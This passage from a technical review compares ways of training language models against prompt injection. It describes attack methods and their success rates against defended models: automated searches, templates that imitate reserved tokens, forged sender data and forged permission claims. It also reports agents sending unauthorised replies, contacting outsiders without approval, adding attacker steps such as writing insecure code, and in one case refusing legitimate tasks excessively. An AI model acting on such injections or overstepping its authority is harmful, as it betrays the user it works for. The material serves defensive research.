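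LocalAlign's result under PISmith is a poor predictor of its result in such a test. *PISmith* reports that searches such as TAP often do worse than a trained attacker, and the Meta-SecAlign results on SEP show the same pattern. However, SecOPD, the token-scoring defence, mostly resisted a trained attacker but not the genetic search. An ASR well above 25.5% would not be surprising for LocalAlign, because it shares most of its recipe with Meta-SecAlign, including the DPO loss and the plain wording of its injections.

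The test would be fairly easy to run. Gong and colleagues have released both LocalAlign models. Chen and colleagues have released a cheaper version of the genetic search, which they estimate would cost less than $200 to run on all 80 AgentDojo cases, even if every attack used its full 800 attempts.

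## What searching the input costs, and what it adds

The main reason for working on the target side is that searching the input takes far more compute. Gong and colleagues report that ordinary fine-tuning takes them about 2.5 hours on two H100 GPUs, or 5 GPU-hours. They estimate that running GCG during training would take 31,928 GPU-hours. That is about 6,400 times as much. They describe the difference as more than four orders of magnitude, but the ratio exceeds 10,000 only if one divides by 2.5 hours, which leaves out the second GPU.

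The estimate seems to be based on a full GCG search for every example. At 100 minutes each, the 19,157 examples in Meta-SecAlign's training set would take 31,928 hours. Chen and colleagues put the fastest gradient-based attack at about one GPU-minute per example, so a single pass over the same examples would take about 320 GPU-hours, which is 64 times the compute of ordinary training instead of 6,400 times. Neither group trained a model this way, though, and a faster search may find weaker attacks.

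The table compares these figures with those Chen and colleagues measured for their own method, which uses language models to search for attacks. Chen's group used H200 GPUs and Gong's group used H100s, so only the large differences are informative.

| Training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, small model | 5 |
| GCG for every example, small model | 31,928 (estimate) |
| Fastest gradient attacks, one pass | about 320 (estimate, search only) |
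| Search with language models, Llama-3.1-8B | 288, plus API calls |
| Reuse of the attacks from that search, Qwen3.6-27B | 56 |

LocalAlign probably takes more than 5 GPU-hours. It trains the model twice, once for the warm-up and once on the near targets, and has the model write three short texts for each example. Gong and colleagues don't report the total, but two rounds of training would take about 10 GPU-hours, plus the time to generate some 57,000 short texts. By comparison, the model under training wrote about 4.6 million trial responses in the search by Chen and colleagues.

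### Perturbing the numbers behind the words

A search takes much less compute if the attack doesn't have to be text. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of search to defend against jailbreaks. Its method, CAT, adjusts the numbers that represent each token of a harmful request to make the harmful answer more likely. It takes ten gradient steps, and no token may move by more than 5% to 10% of the average size of a token's representation.

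R2D2, the training method of Mazeika and colleagues that keeps a pool of GCG attacks, needed about 128 times as many passes through the model as CAT for each attack, and 299 times as many for the whole training. The model trained with R2D2 was also less useful than earlier tests suggested. Those tests used the normal chat format to measure safety but not utility, and in that format the model refused many harmless requests.

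Xhonneux and colleagues also built a version with preference pairs, called CAPO. The preferred response $y_w$ is a refusal, the rejected response $y_l$ is a harmful answer, and $\delta$ is the perturbation of the request $x$. The loss is

$$\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x+\delta)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

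In CAPO, the reference model receives the request without the perturbation. Two years later, SecPO made this its main change to DPO. Xhonneux and colleagues arrived at this design for CAPO by trial, because DPO training became unstable when the reference model also received the attack. The clean input in CAPO is still a harmful request that the reference model has to refuse, whereas in SecPO it is an ordinary task.

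Unlike the DPO and SecPO losses, the squared loss also has a minimum at a finite value of $h$. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the minimum is at $h = 5$, and the loss rises again if the refusal's lead grows beyond that.

A perturbed request stays close to the original, so perturbation doesn't cover attacks that reword the request completely. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to rephrase each harmful request persuasively, then perturbs the rephrased version. The table shows some of the results for Zephyr-7B. As before, "any attack" counts the requests for which at least one attack succeeded, and XSTest compliance measures how often the model answers safe prompts that sound dangerous.

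| Training | Rephrasing | PAIR | GCG | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| R2D2 | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| CAT | 40.0% | 42.5% | 5.0% | 70.0% | 50.8% |
| Rephrasings only | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

R2D2 trains on GCG attacks and stops them completely, but rephrased requests still get through most of the time. Training only on rephrasings leaves a model vulnerable to GCG instead. One kind of search evidently can't cover all the ways to word an attack, even when the attacker's goal stays the same. MixAT defends against both kinds of attack and takes roughly as much compute as the continuous methods. Adding GCG attacks to MixAT makes training take eight times as much compute and lowers the attack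 success rate from 15.0% to 7.5%, a difference of three requests out of 40.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the model's hidden states instead of its input. In the same comparison, its "any attack" results ranged from 40.0% for one Llama-3-8B version to 97.5% for one Zephyr version.

The continuous approach did badly against prompt injection in the one trial that Chen and colleagues report. They added ten adjustable vectors to each injection, in one of three places, and optimised them for five or ten steps before each DPO update. Static attacks on SEP then succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on plain text injections. The two versions with the lowest attack success rate scored only 25.9% and 38.9% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 46.7% after ordinary training.

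The trial is limited evidence against the approach. It used only static attacks, which ordinary training already blocks, so it couldn't have shown an improvement against adaptive ones. The adjustable vectors also started as common filler words in otherwise plain injections. The MixAT results suggest starting from a strong rewording instead, which the trial didn't do.

### Searching with language models

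Chen and colleagues settled on a search in which language models write and judge the injections. The 240 attempts per training example come from eight separate searches of 30 rounds each. After each round, the attacker model revises its injections using the judge model's scores and comments. The searches for all 256 examples in a batch run at the same time, which keeps the run to 18 hours on 16 GPUs. Half of the GPUs handle training, and the other half generate responses to the trial injections.

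Chen and colleagues pay to use Google models as the attacker and judge, and their settings imply about nine million calls. They don't report the cost, but even at a tenth of a cent per call it would be about $9,000, more than many academic groups would spend on one training run.

This search takes about as many GPU-hours as the estimated total for the fastest gradient attacks, before counting the calls. A gradient search could also run on 16 GPUs at once and finish in about 20 hours. The better argument for using language models is that they can rewrite the whole injection, which GCG can't.

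Much of the search may also be wasted. With the SecPO loss, the search rarely finds an effective injection after update 30 of about 75. The model is still vulnerable at that point, since a longer search of a different kind succeeds against the finished model 12.3% of the time. The search probably fails because 240 attempts are no longer enough. A developer could perhaps search less at the start, when plain injections still work, and use the saved compute for longer searches later.

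### What the stronger attacks contribute

Chen's full method changes both the training attacks and the loss. To separate their effects, Chen and colleagues also trained models on the searched attacks with the old DPO loss. The table gives success rates on SEP for the same three adaptive attacks and attempt limits as before. The column for plain attacks and DPO shows the results for Meta-SecAlign.

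| Model and attack | Plain attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, DPO | Searched attacks, SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, genetic | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TAP | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, genetic | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, TAP | 90.1% | 46.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PISmith | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Searched attacks and the SecPO loss each help in every row, by more than chance could explain. How much each contributes is less clear. Under the genetic search, the attacks account for most of the improvement on Llama, while the loss accounts for most of it on Qwen.

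The three test attacks all differ from the one that produced the training data, but they still use language models to write the injections, so they are closer to the training attacks than GCG is. When Chen and colleagues ran GCG on the Llama model trained on searched attacks, it succeeded 8.7% of the time with DPO and 5.8% with SecPO. Templates that imitate the reserved tokens succeeded 9.7% of the time with DPO and 10.6% with SecPO, so the new loss didn't help against them.

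Chen and colleagues isolated the effect of the attacks more cleanly in a separate experiment. SecOPD, the token-scoring defence of Peng and colleagues, originally trains on simple, unoptimised injections. Chen and colleagues replaced these with their searched ones and kept everything else the same. On Qwen3.6-27B, this lowered the success rate of the genetic search from 86.7% to 34.4%, and that of PISmith from 9.0% to 0.4%. On DTaP-Bench, the benchmark of simulated agent tasks, the success rate of prewritten injections fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. The rate without any defence was 52.4%, so the original SecOPD had lowered it by only 4 percentage points.

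Target-side training with SecOPD gives the model very detailed feedback on its responses, but that feedback did not make up for training on plain wordings.

### Reusing attacks on another model

Chen and colleagues ran the search only against Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen3.6-27B, they reused the resulting injections, paired them with Qwen's own responses, and trained for 7 hours on eight H200s. The Qwen training isn't adversarial in the strict sense, because they didn't search for the inputs on which the current model does worst.

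Training on reused attacks still works well. With the SecPO loss, the genetic search succeeds about equally often against the Llama model that faced live attacks (12.3%) and the Qwen model that trained on reused ones (13.3%). With DPO, training on reused attacks appears to defend less well against the genetic search but better against PISmith. The two base models differ in too many ways to tell how much reuse weakens the defense. A fair test would train a second copy of Llama on the saved attacks.

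Reused attacks can be useful in training even if they fail against the new model. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report in *GPT-Red* that attacks tailored to one model often fail against others, yet Qwen still learned a great deal from the saved injections. The search may help mainly by supplying many varied and persuasive injections, rather than by fitting them closely to the current model. If so, a language model might write many of them in one attempt, without a search, much as LocalAlign generates near targets. Comparing injections produced by the same attacker model with and without search would test this.

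The resistance also carries over to agents, although the training data contains no agent tasks. On AgentDojo, the genetic search with 800 attempts succeeded in 7 of 80 cases (8.8%) against the new Qwen model, compared with 63 against Meta-SecAlign. The median successful attack cost $13.20 instead of $2.56. Instructions written onto images never succeeded in up to 1,600 attempts, even though the model had trained only on text. Average utility on six general benchmarks was 89.1%, compared with 88.9% without a defence. The agent could still act on information in the data, for instance by buying different shoes after reading that the first pair had a poor rating.

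Chen and colleagues have released the attacks found by searching, so other developers can train on them for little more than the price of ordinary fine-tuning. This weakens the argument that target-side training is cheaper. But someone still has to pay for new searches as attackers change their methods, and attackers can also study the released attacks.

### Training the attacker as well

The attacker model in Chen's search is not trained. It is given comments on its recent attempts, but it starts over with each example. AI companies have more computing power and can train the attacker too. Two OpenAI papers show the progression from a fixed attacker to a trained one.

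*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini against a fixed attacker. In each task, a trusted message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a less trusted message to make the model break it. The attacker tests its messages on the current version of the model within a fixed budget. A short program, rather than another model, then checks whether the model followed the rule. The attacker usually plays the user, so most of these tasks are closer to jailbreaks than to prompt injection.

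Any response that breaks the rule counts, so the attacker doesn't need a particular one. This brings the search closer to the full inner problem, in which both the wording and the target vary. The search can end with whichever violation is easiest to elicit. But the rule still limits the possible violations, and simple rules that a program can check cover only a narrow range of what attackers want.

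Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bounties for success. The attackers broke the original model in 36.2% of tasks and the trained one in 11.7%, even though they averaged 52 attempts per task against the trained model and 33 against the original. On an internal set of static prompt injections, the share the model resisted rose from 44% to 100%, but on a public benchmark it rose only from 88% to 91%. The model's answers became slightly less popular, with its win rate against an older OpenAI model falling from 71% to 66%.

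Some of the training tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and the model fails them if it refuses. Without these tasks, average robustness was slightly higher, at 95.7%, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 95.0% to 83.1%. A target-side method that always rewards ignoring the injected instruction has no comparable penalty for needless refusals.

Guo and colleagues then froze the defended model and trained an attacker against it with reinforcement learning. The attacker rarely succeeded at first, but its success rate climbed throughout training. A model that resists a fixed attacker can therefore still have weaknesses that a learning attacker can find.

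Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker and defender together. Their attacker, GPT-Red, earns a reward when it makes the defender fail, and the defender earns one when it resists and finishes its task. In most prompt-injection tasks, the attacker can change only one tool result or a few unimportant files. In a controlled experiment with a smaller model, joint training produced more robust defenders than training against fixed attackers, including those that could refine their attempts. When trained against only one defender, the attacker tended to repeat a narrow set of attacks, so the full-scale run used many defenders.

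Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for a recent production model in the GPT-5 series, though they don't report GPU-hours. Few organisations have access to that much computing, but a university group was able to run the search with a fixed attacker.

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. To make the test harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues trained on the less successful half of the attacks and tested on the more successful half. They also kept whole datasets and all of agentic coding out of the training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in these held-out tests, and 89% in the test where it did best. It also resisted every attack in a collection from a 2025 competition, but people had written those attacks against older models.

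When GPT-Red itself attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios, fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded. This is an average over attempts, so it can't be compared with the 8.8% that the Qwen model scored over 800 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attack would succeed within ten attempts in about a third of cases. The training attacks also came from GPT-Red, so a different attacker might do better.

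It is hard to tell how much of GPT-5.6's robustness comes from GPT-Red. Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, but each new model also differs in other ways. Wallace and colleagues don't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without these attacks.

An outside test of GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, gives some idea of what such training achieves. Chen and colleagues' genetic search succeeded against it in 9 of 80 AgentDojo cases, compared with 7 against their own much smaller Qwen model, a difference that could easily be chance. The result suggests that a modest search combined with a suitable loss can match a far more expensive effort on this benchmark, though GPT-5.5 has to serve many more purposes.

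### Does robustness carry over between wording and target?

Searching the wording seems to help against near targets too. Chen's search-trained model was trained on random targets, yet it followed 12.3% of the close injections in DTaP-Bench, compared with 55.1% for Meta-SecAlign. The two models were also trained with different losses. Still, the search probably explains a good part of the gap, because the SecOPD experiment changed only the attacks, and close cases make up about a quarter of DTaP-Bench. Chen and colleagues don't report SecOPD's results for those cases separately.

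One possible reason is that the search makes far targets harder to recognise. In the training example where the user wants a program for prime numbers and the attacker wants an anagram, the search found an injection that presents the anagram as a required part of the programming task, so the model can no longer reject it just for being off topic. Near targets remove the same shortcut by changing the attacker's goal instead of the wording.

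But the search in that example improved the input without updating the target, and the rejected response still contains only the anagram. A model that fell for the injection would probably write the program and then add the anagram, so training penalises a response that the attack is unlikely to produce. This may be one reason why so many of the remaining successful attacks add something to the user's task instead of replacing it.

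The protection is also incomplete, since close injections still work about twice as often as others. Commercial models show a similar pattern in the same tests. GPT-5.5 followed 27.2% of close injections, compared with 20.8% of all injections, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.0 followed 4.4% compared with 2.2%. Even extensive safety training doesn't seem to make close injections as easy to resist as distant ones.

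However, near targets seem to offer some protection against wordings the model has never seen. The best evidence is the PISmith test by Gong and colleagues, in which attacks succeeded about two and a half times as often against Meta-SecAlign as against LocalAlign.

For comparison, adding searched attacks to Meta-SecAlign, without changing the loss, cut PISmith's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B to a quarter. The datasets differ, and possibly the number of attempts, so this is only weak evidence that searching for attack wordings helps more against PISmith. LocalAlign achieved its reduction with a small fraction of the compute.

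No published experiment compares LocalAlign and SecPO directly. A developer can combine them with little extra work by mixing LocalAlign's pairs with the released pairs found by search, but the mixture would still lack examples that have both a near target and optimised wording.

Covering that combination would take a new search, because each released injection is written for its own unrelated task. The method would need only a small change, since a developer could start Chen's search from one of LocalAlign's generated instructions instead of a randomly drawn one. The number of attempts would stay the same, so the search should again take around 288 GPU-hours for an 8B model, plus the API calls.

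## Where target-side training should be expected to fail

A preference pair can teach a model only the difference between its two responses. In LocalAlign's pairs, one response answers the user's question and the other obeys an instruction hidden in the data. This kind of training should therefore fail when an attack contains no instruction, when a single response can both answer the question and obey the hidden instruction, and when obeying that instruction is harmless or is what the user wants. Its success also depends on how capable the starting model is and how closely the training examples resemble real tasks. Searching for better attack wordings wouldn't remove most of these problems, because it produces pairs of the same form.

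### False evidence with no instruction

An attacker can mislead the model without inserting an instruction, for example by adding a false update to a weather forecast. Gong and colleagues measured this weakness on three sets of questions about retrieved documents, using false passages from the benchmark by Geng and colleagues. On average, attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time without a defence, 57.6% with Meta-SecAlign and 52.6% with LocalAlign. Geng and colleagues' own tests suggested a larger benefit, but those tests probably compared two different base models.

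More targets of the same kind would help little, because LocalAlign leaves out such cases so that the model still reacts to genuine changes in the data.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a general version of this problem. Suppose an agent reads a claim it can't check, and an honest source and an attacker would both have written the same text. The agent will then act on the claim with the same probability $p$ whoever wrote it. If the claim is false, the agent makes a mistake with probability $p$, and if it is true, with probability $1-p$. The two error rates add up to 1, so training can lower one only by raising the other.

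The proof doesn't show how often agents will meet such claims. In practice, agents may have clues, such as another passage that contradicts the false one. Training could teach a model to use these clues, but the developer would need examples of conflicting evidence rather than hidden instructions.

False information can also make an agent act, even without an instruction. Chen and colleagues expect attackers to use things like false bug reports, which could lead a coding agent to install a malicious package.

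Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, tested a related attack that disguises the attacker's text as data the agent normally trusts, such as the sender's name on an email. Their agent used GPT-5.2, which had already been trained against injected instructions. On AgentDojo tasks, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and disguised data 49.1% of the time. The contrast holds only for static attacks, since an adaptive search for injected instructions succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 86% of cases, according to figures Chen and colleagues collected.

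Nobody seems to have run this test on LocalAlign, but it would probably do badly too, because its pairs don't train the model to tell which parts of the data to trust. The table shows how some defences outside the model performed.

| Defence | ASR for disguised data | Utility without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes in field names, which an attacker can't guess | 28.7% | 83.3% |
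| Rules that restrict tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strict tracking of which data influences each action | 0% | 36.5% |

Only strict tracking stopped every attack, and it reduced the agent's utility by more than half. Better targets might help here, because the structure of a tool's output indicates which parts an outsider could have written. A developer could pair the answer based on the real sender with the answer based on the forged one. Choi and colleagues likewise suggest extending training to separate trusted from untrusted data.

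### Steps added to the user's task

Many attacks leave the user's task intact and add something to it, as in 75 of the 140 DTaP-Bench attacks that still worked against Chen's search-trained Qwen model. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a Python environment. According to a file in the project, the tests also required a new program with a weak security function. The agent repaired the environment, then wrote and ran the program.

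Even when attacks failed, the model completed only about 76% of the users' tasks. It would probably have failed some of the other 65 tasks anyway, so the attacks may have interfered with the user's task even less often than the count suggests.

A pair made of a right answer and a wrong answer represents these attacks badly. Let $y_c$ be the correct response and $e$ the attacker's addition. The log-probability of a response that contains both is

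$$\log\pi_\theta(y_c,e\mid x)=\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x,y_c)$$

Training on the usual pair raises the first term and makes $e$ less likely as a complete response. However, it never evaluates the second term, the probability of adding $e$ after a correct answer. Jailbreak defences have the same problem, because training does not determine how the model behaves after prefixes it has not seen.

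Suppose an undefended model does the attacker's task instead of the user's in 70% of its responses. In the other 30% it answers the user first, and in half of those it then does the attacker's task too. The attack therefore succeeds 85% of the time, and 15% of responses are mixed. If training raises the share of responses that start with the right answer to 95%, but half of those go on to the attacker's task as before, the attack still succeeds 52.5% of the time and the share of mixed responses rises to 47.5%.

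This example is somewhat too pessimistic, because the preferred response normally ends with a stop token, and training makes that token more likely too. But raising its probability from 50% to 100% adds only 0.69 to the response's log-probability, while training can change the log-probabilities of whole responses by hundreds. The loss can therefore get close to zero without the model learning to stop.

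Better targets could help a lot here. The developer could use the correct answer followed by the attacker's addition as the rejected response. Both responses would start with the same text, whose log-probability cancels in the DPO loss, so the pair would train only the choice between stopping and adding $e$. Such pairs don't make the correct answer more likely, so the developer would have to mix them with ordinary pairs. SecOPD, which scores each token, can already penalise an addition separately, but nobody appears to have tested LocalAlign with rejected responses of this kind.

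Chen's model was trained on injections found by search, so this weakness isn't unique to target-side training. It should affect LocalAlign at least as much, though this is an inference, because LocalAlign hasn't had the same audit.

For agents, the harder problem is deciding which steps belong to the task, since successful injections often present the attacker's action as a necessary step. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that models make similar mistakes even without an attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, an email thread contained one request the user had authorised and one unauthorised request to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rates fell to 12%, 0% and 0%. A clear limit from the user can prevent some of these mistakes without new training.

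### Near targets that are acceptable answers

Open-ended tasks have many good answers, so a near target may be one of them, whereas any response to a true-or-false question that differs from the correct one is wrong. In the earlier example where the user asks for an omelette recipe, LocalAlign's generator could write an instruction to give a vegetarian recipe for the same dish. A mushroom omelette recipe would then become the rejected response, although the user might be happy with it.

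LocalAlign never checks that the rejected response is wrong. A model that wrote the mushroom recipe on the tampered input may have obeyed the injection, so the label isn't entirely mistaken. But the pair records only what the model wrote, not why, so training makes a good recipe less likely. The margin-aware weighting can amplify this mistake.

This failure is inferred, because Gong and colleagues don't count how many of their rejected responses a user would accept. LocalAlign scored at most 1.4 points lower than Meta-SecAlign on AlpacaEval2, so any damage to the average answer is small. But the benchmark uses only one answer per request, so it wouldn't show whether the model's answers had become less varied.

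Generating more near targets would produce more mislabelled pairs. A developer could instead use another model to check whether the rejected response would satisfy the user, and drop the pair if it would. For very open-ended tasks, far targets may be safer.

SecOPD's token scores avoid part of the problem, because the mushroom recipe gets no penalty if it is as likely on the tampered input as on the clean one. If the injection has made it much more likely, the penalty reflects that influence, even though the recipe itself is fine.

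### Evidence in several passages

The Llama version of LocalAlign did worst on HotpotQA against templates with imitation tokens. Gong and colleagues suggest this may be because the questions require facts from several passages. For example, one passage might name a film's director and another the director's birthplace.

LocalAlign's pairs provide little training for this, because they come from a general collection of instructions and the rejected response answers a separate instruction. An attack could also change an intermediate fact, such as the director's name, so that the model infers the wrong birthplace from it.

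The explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. With ordinary templates, LocalAlign's ASRs on HotpotQA and Qasper were almost the same, although each Qasper question is about a single research paper. Combining passages can't be the whole reason for the gap under the adapted templates.

Injections in several places don't seem to be the main difficulty either. In 123 DTaP-Bench cases with at least two injections, attacks succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 33.3% of the time, compared with 45.9% across the whole benchmark. They succeeded against Chen's search-trained model in four of the 123 cases.

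Better targets seem likely to help with this weakness. A developer could generate near targets, including wrong intermediate facts, for questions with several passages. Gong and colleagues also mention defences designed for retrieval, but it would make sense to try the better training data first.

### A weak starting model

LocalAlign assumes that the correct response is already likely. The warm-up helps when a model can do the task but is more likely to follow the injection, though LocalAlign worked fairly well without the warm-up.

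A model may also be unable to do the user's task. The warm-up can't fix this, since it trains the model on its own answers. Gong and colleagues tested only models that already followed instructions well, so this is an inference about weaker models.

If a weak model supplied its own preferred responses, they would often be wrong. For example, if it answers true-or-false questions correctly 70% of the time and the near target is always the opposite answer, 30% of the pairs train it to reject the right answer. LocalAlign also uses the model it is defending to write the injected instructions, and a weak model may violate the prompt's constraints more often.

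Generating more targets with the same model would repeat these mistakes. A stronger model could write the responses instead, but when GPT-5 did this for Meta-SecAlign, the defence became much less effective. It may be better to use the stronger model only to check the responses. The developer could then discard the bad pairs and keep the rest in the weaker model's own words.

### Instructions that the user wants followed

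Some instructions in data are legitimate, such as a colleague's request that the user has told the agent to handle. Target-side pairs always reward ignoring the instruction in the data, so the trained model will probably ignore some legitimate ones too.

The evidence for this is mixed. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks depend on such instructions. The undefended Qwen3.6-27B completed 43 of them, its Meta-SecAlign version 46 and Chen's search-trained version 43. Claude Opus 5.0 completed 42 and GPT-5.5 completed 50, and Chen and colleagues attribute much of Claude's lower score to excessive refusals. So security training may cause this problem in some models, but it didn't show up in the two defended Qwen models.

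Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a different problem in the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama-3.3-70B. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails and gave an agent a tool for sending replies. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, which in one of them claimed that the agent already had permission to act. When the user asked only for a summary, the agent should not have sent anything. The table shows how often it sent a reply anyway.

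| Model | Email claims permission | Email makes no such claim |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, undefended | 54.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Meta-SecAlign | 88.2% | 85.1% |

They suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist only familiar forms of attack, or that it conflicted with their system prompt, which let the agent act when appropriate. Alternatively, the defended model may use tools more readily. Meta-SecAlign training had made this Llama model much better at completing AgentDojo tasks, and here the rate rose by about 35 points whether or not the email claimed permission. If greater tool use explains the increase, the result may not apply to other base models.

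Both models were also asked to summarise emails and report anything suspicious, in a test using about 4,300 injections written by people. Neither model obeyed any, but the undefended one reported 89.8% of them and the defended one only 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore instructions in data may also stop mentioning them, even when the user wants to know.

Adding more near targets of the current kind would only strengthen the habit of ignoring instructions. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training on examples that look alike but differ in what the user has allowed. In the email case, the preferred response would be to reply if the user had authorised replies, and otherwise only to summarise. Chen and colleagues consider it an open problem to make models follow instructions in data only when they are consistent with the user's request. They warn that an instruction can be relevant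 to the task without being authorised.

Such training would still leave the agent open to false claims about what the user has allowed. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran an adaptive attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 150 scenarios where the user hadn't authorised any emails, with up to 45 attempts per scenario. The attacker mostly forged evidence that the user had given permission, and succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, compared with 0.67% for emails that hadn't been optimised this way. To resist such forgeries reliably, the agent would need to verify what the user had approved, for example with a signed record, or ask the user before acting.
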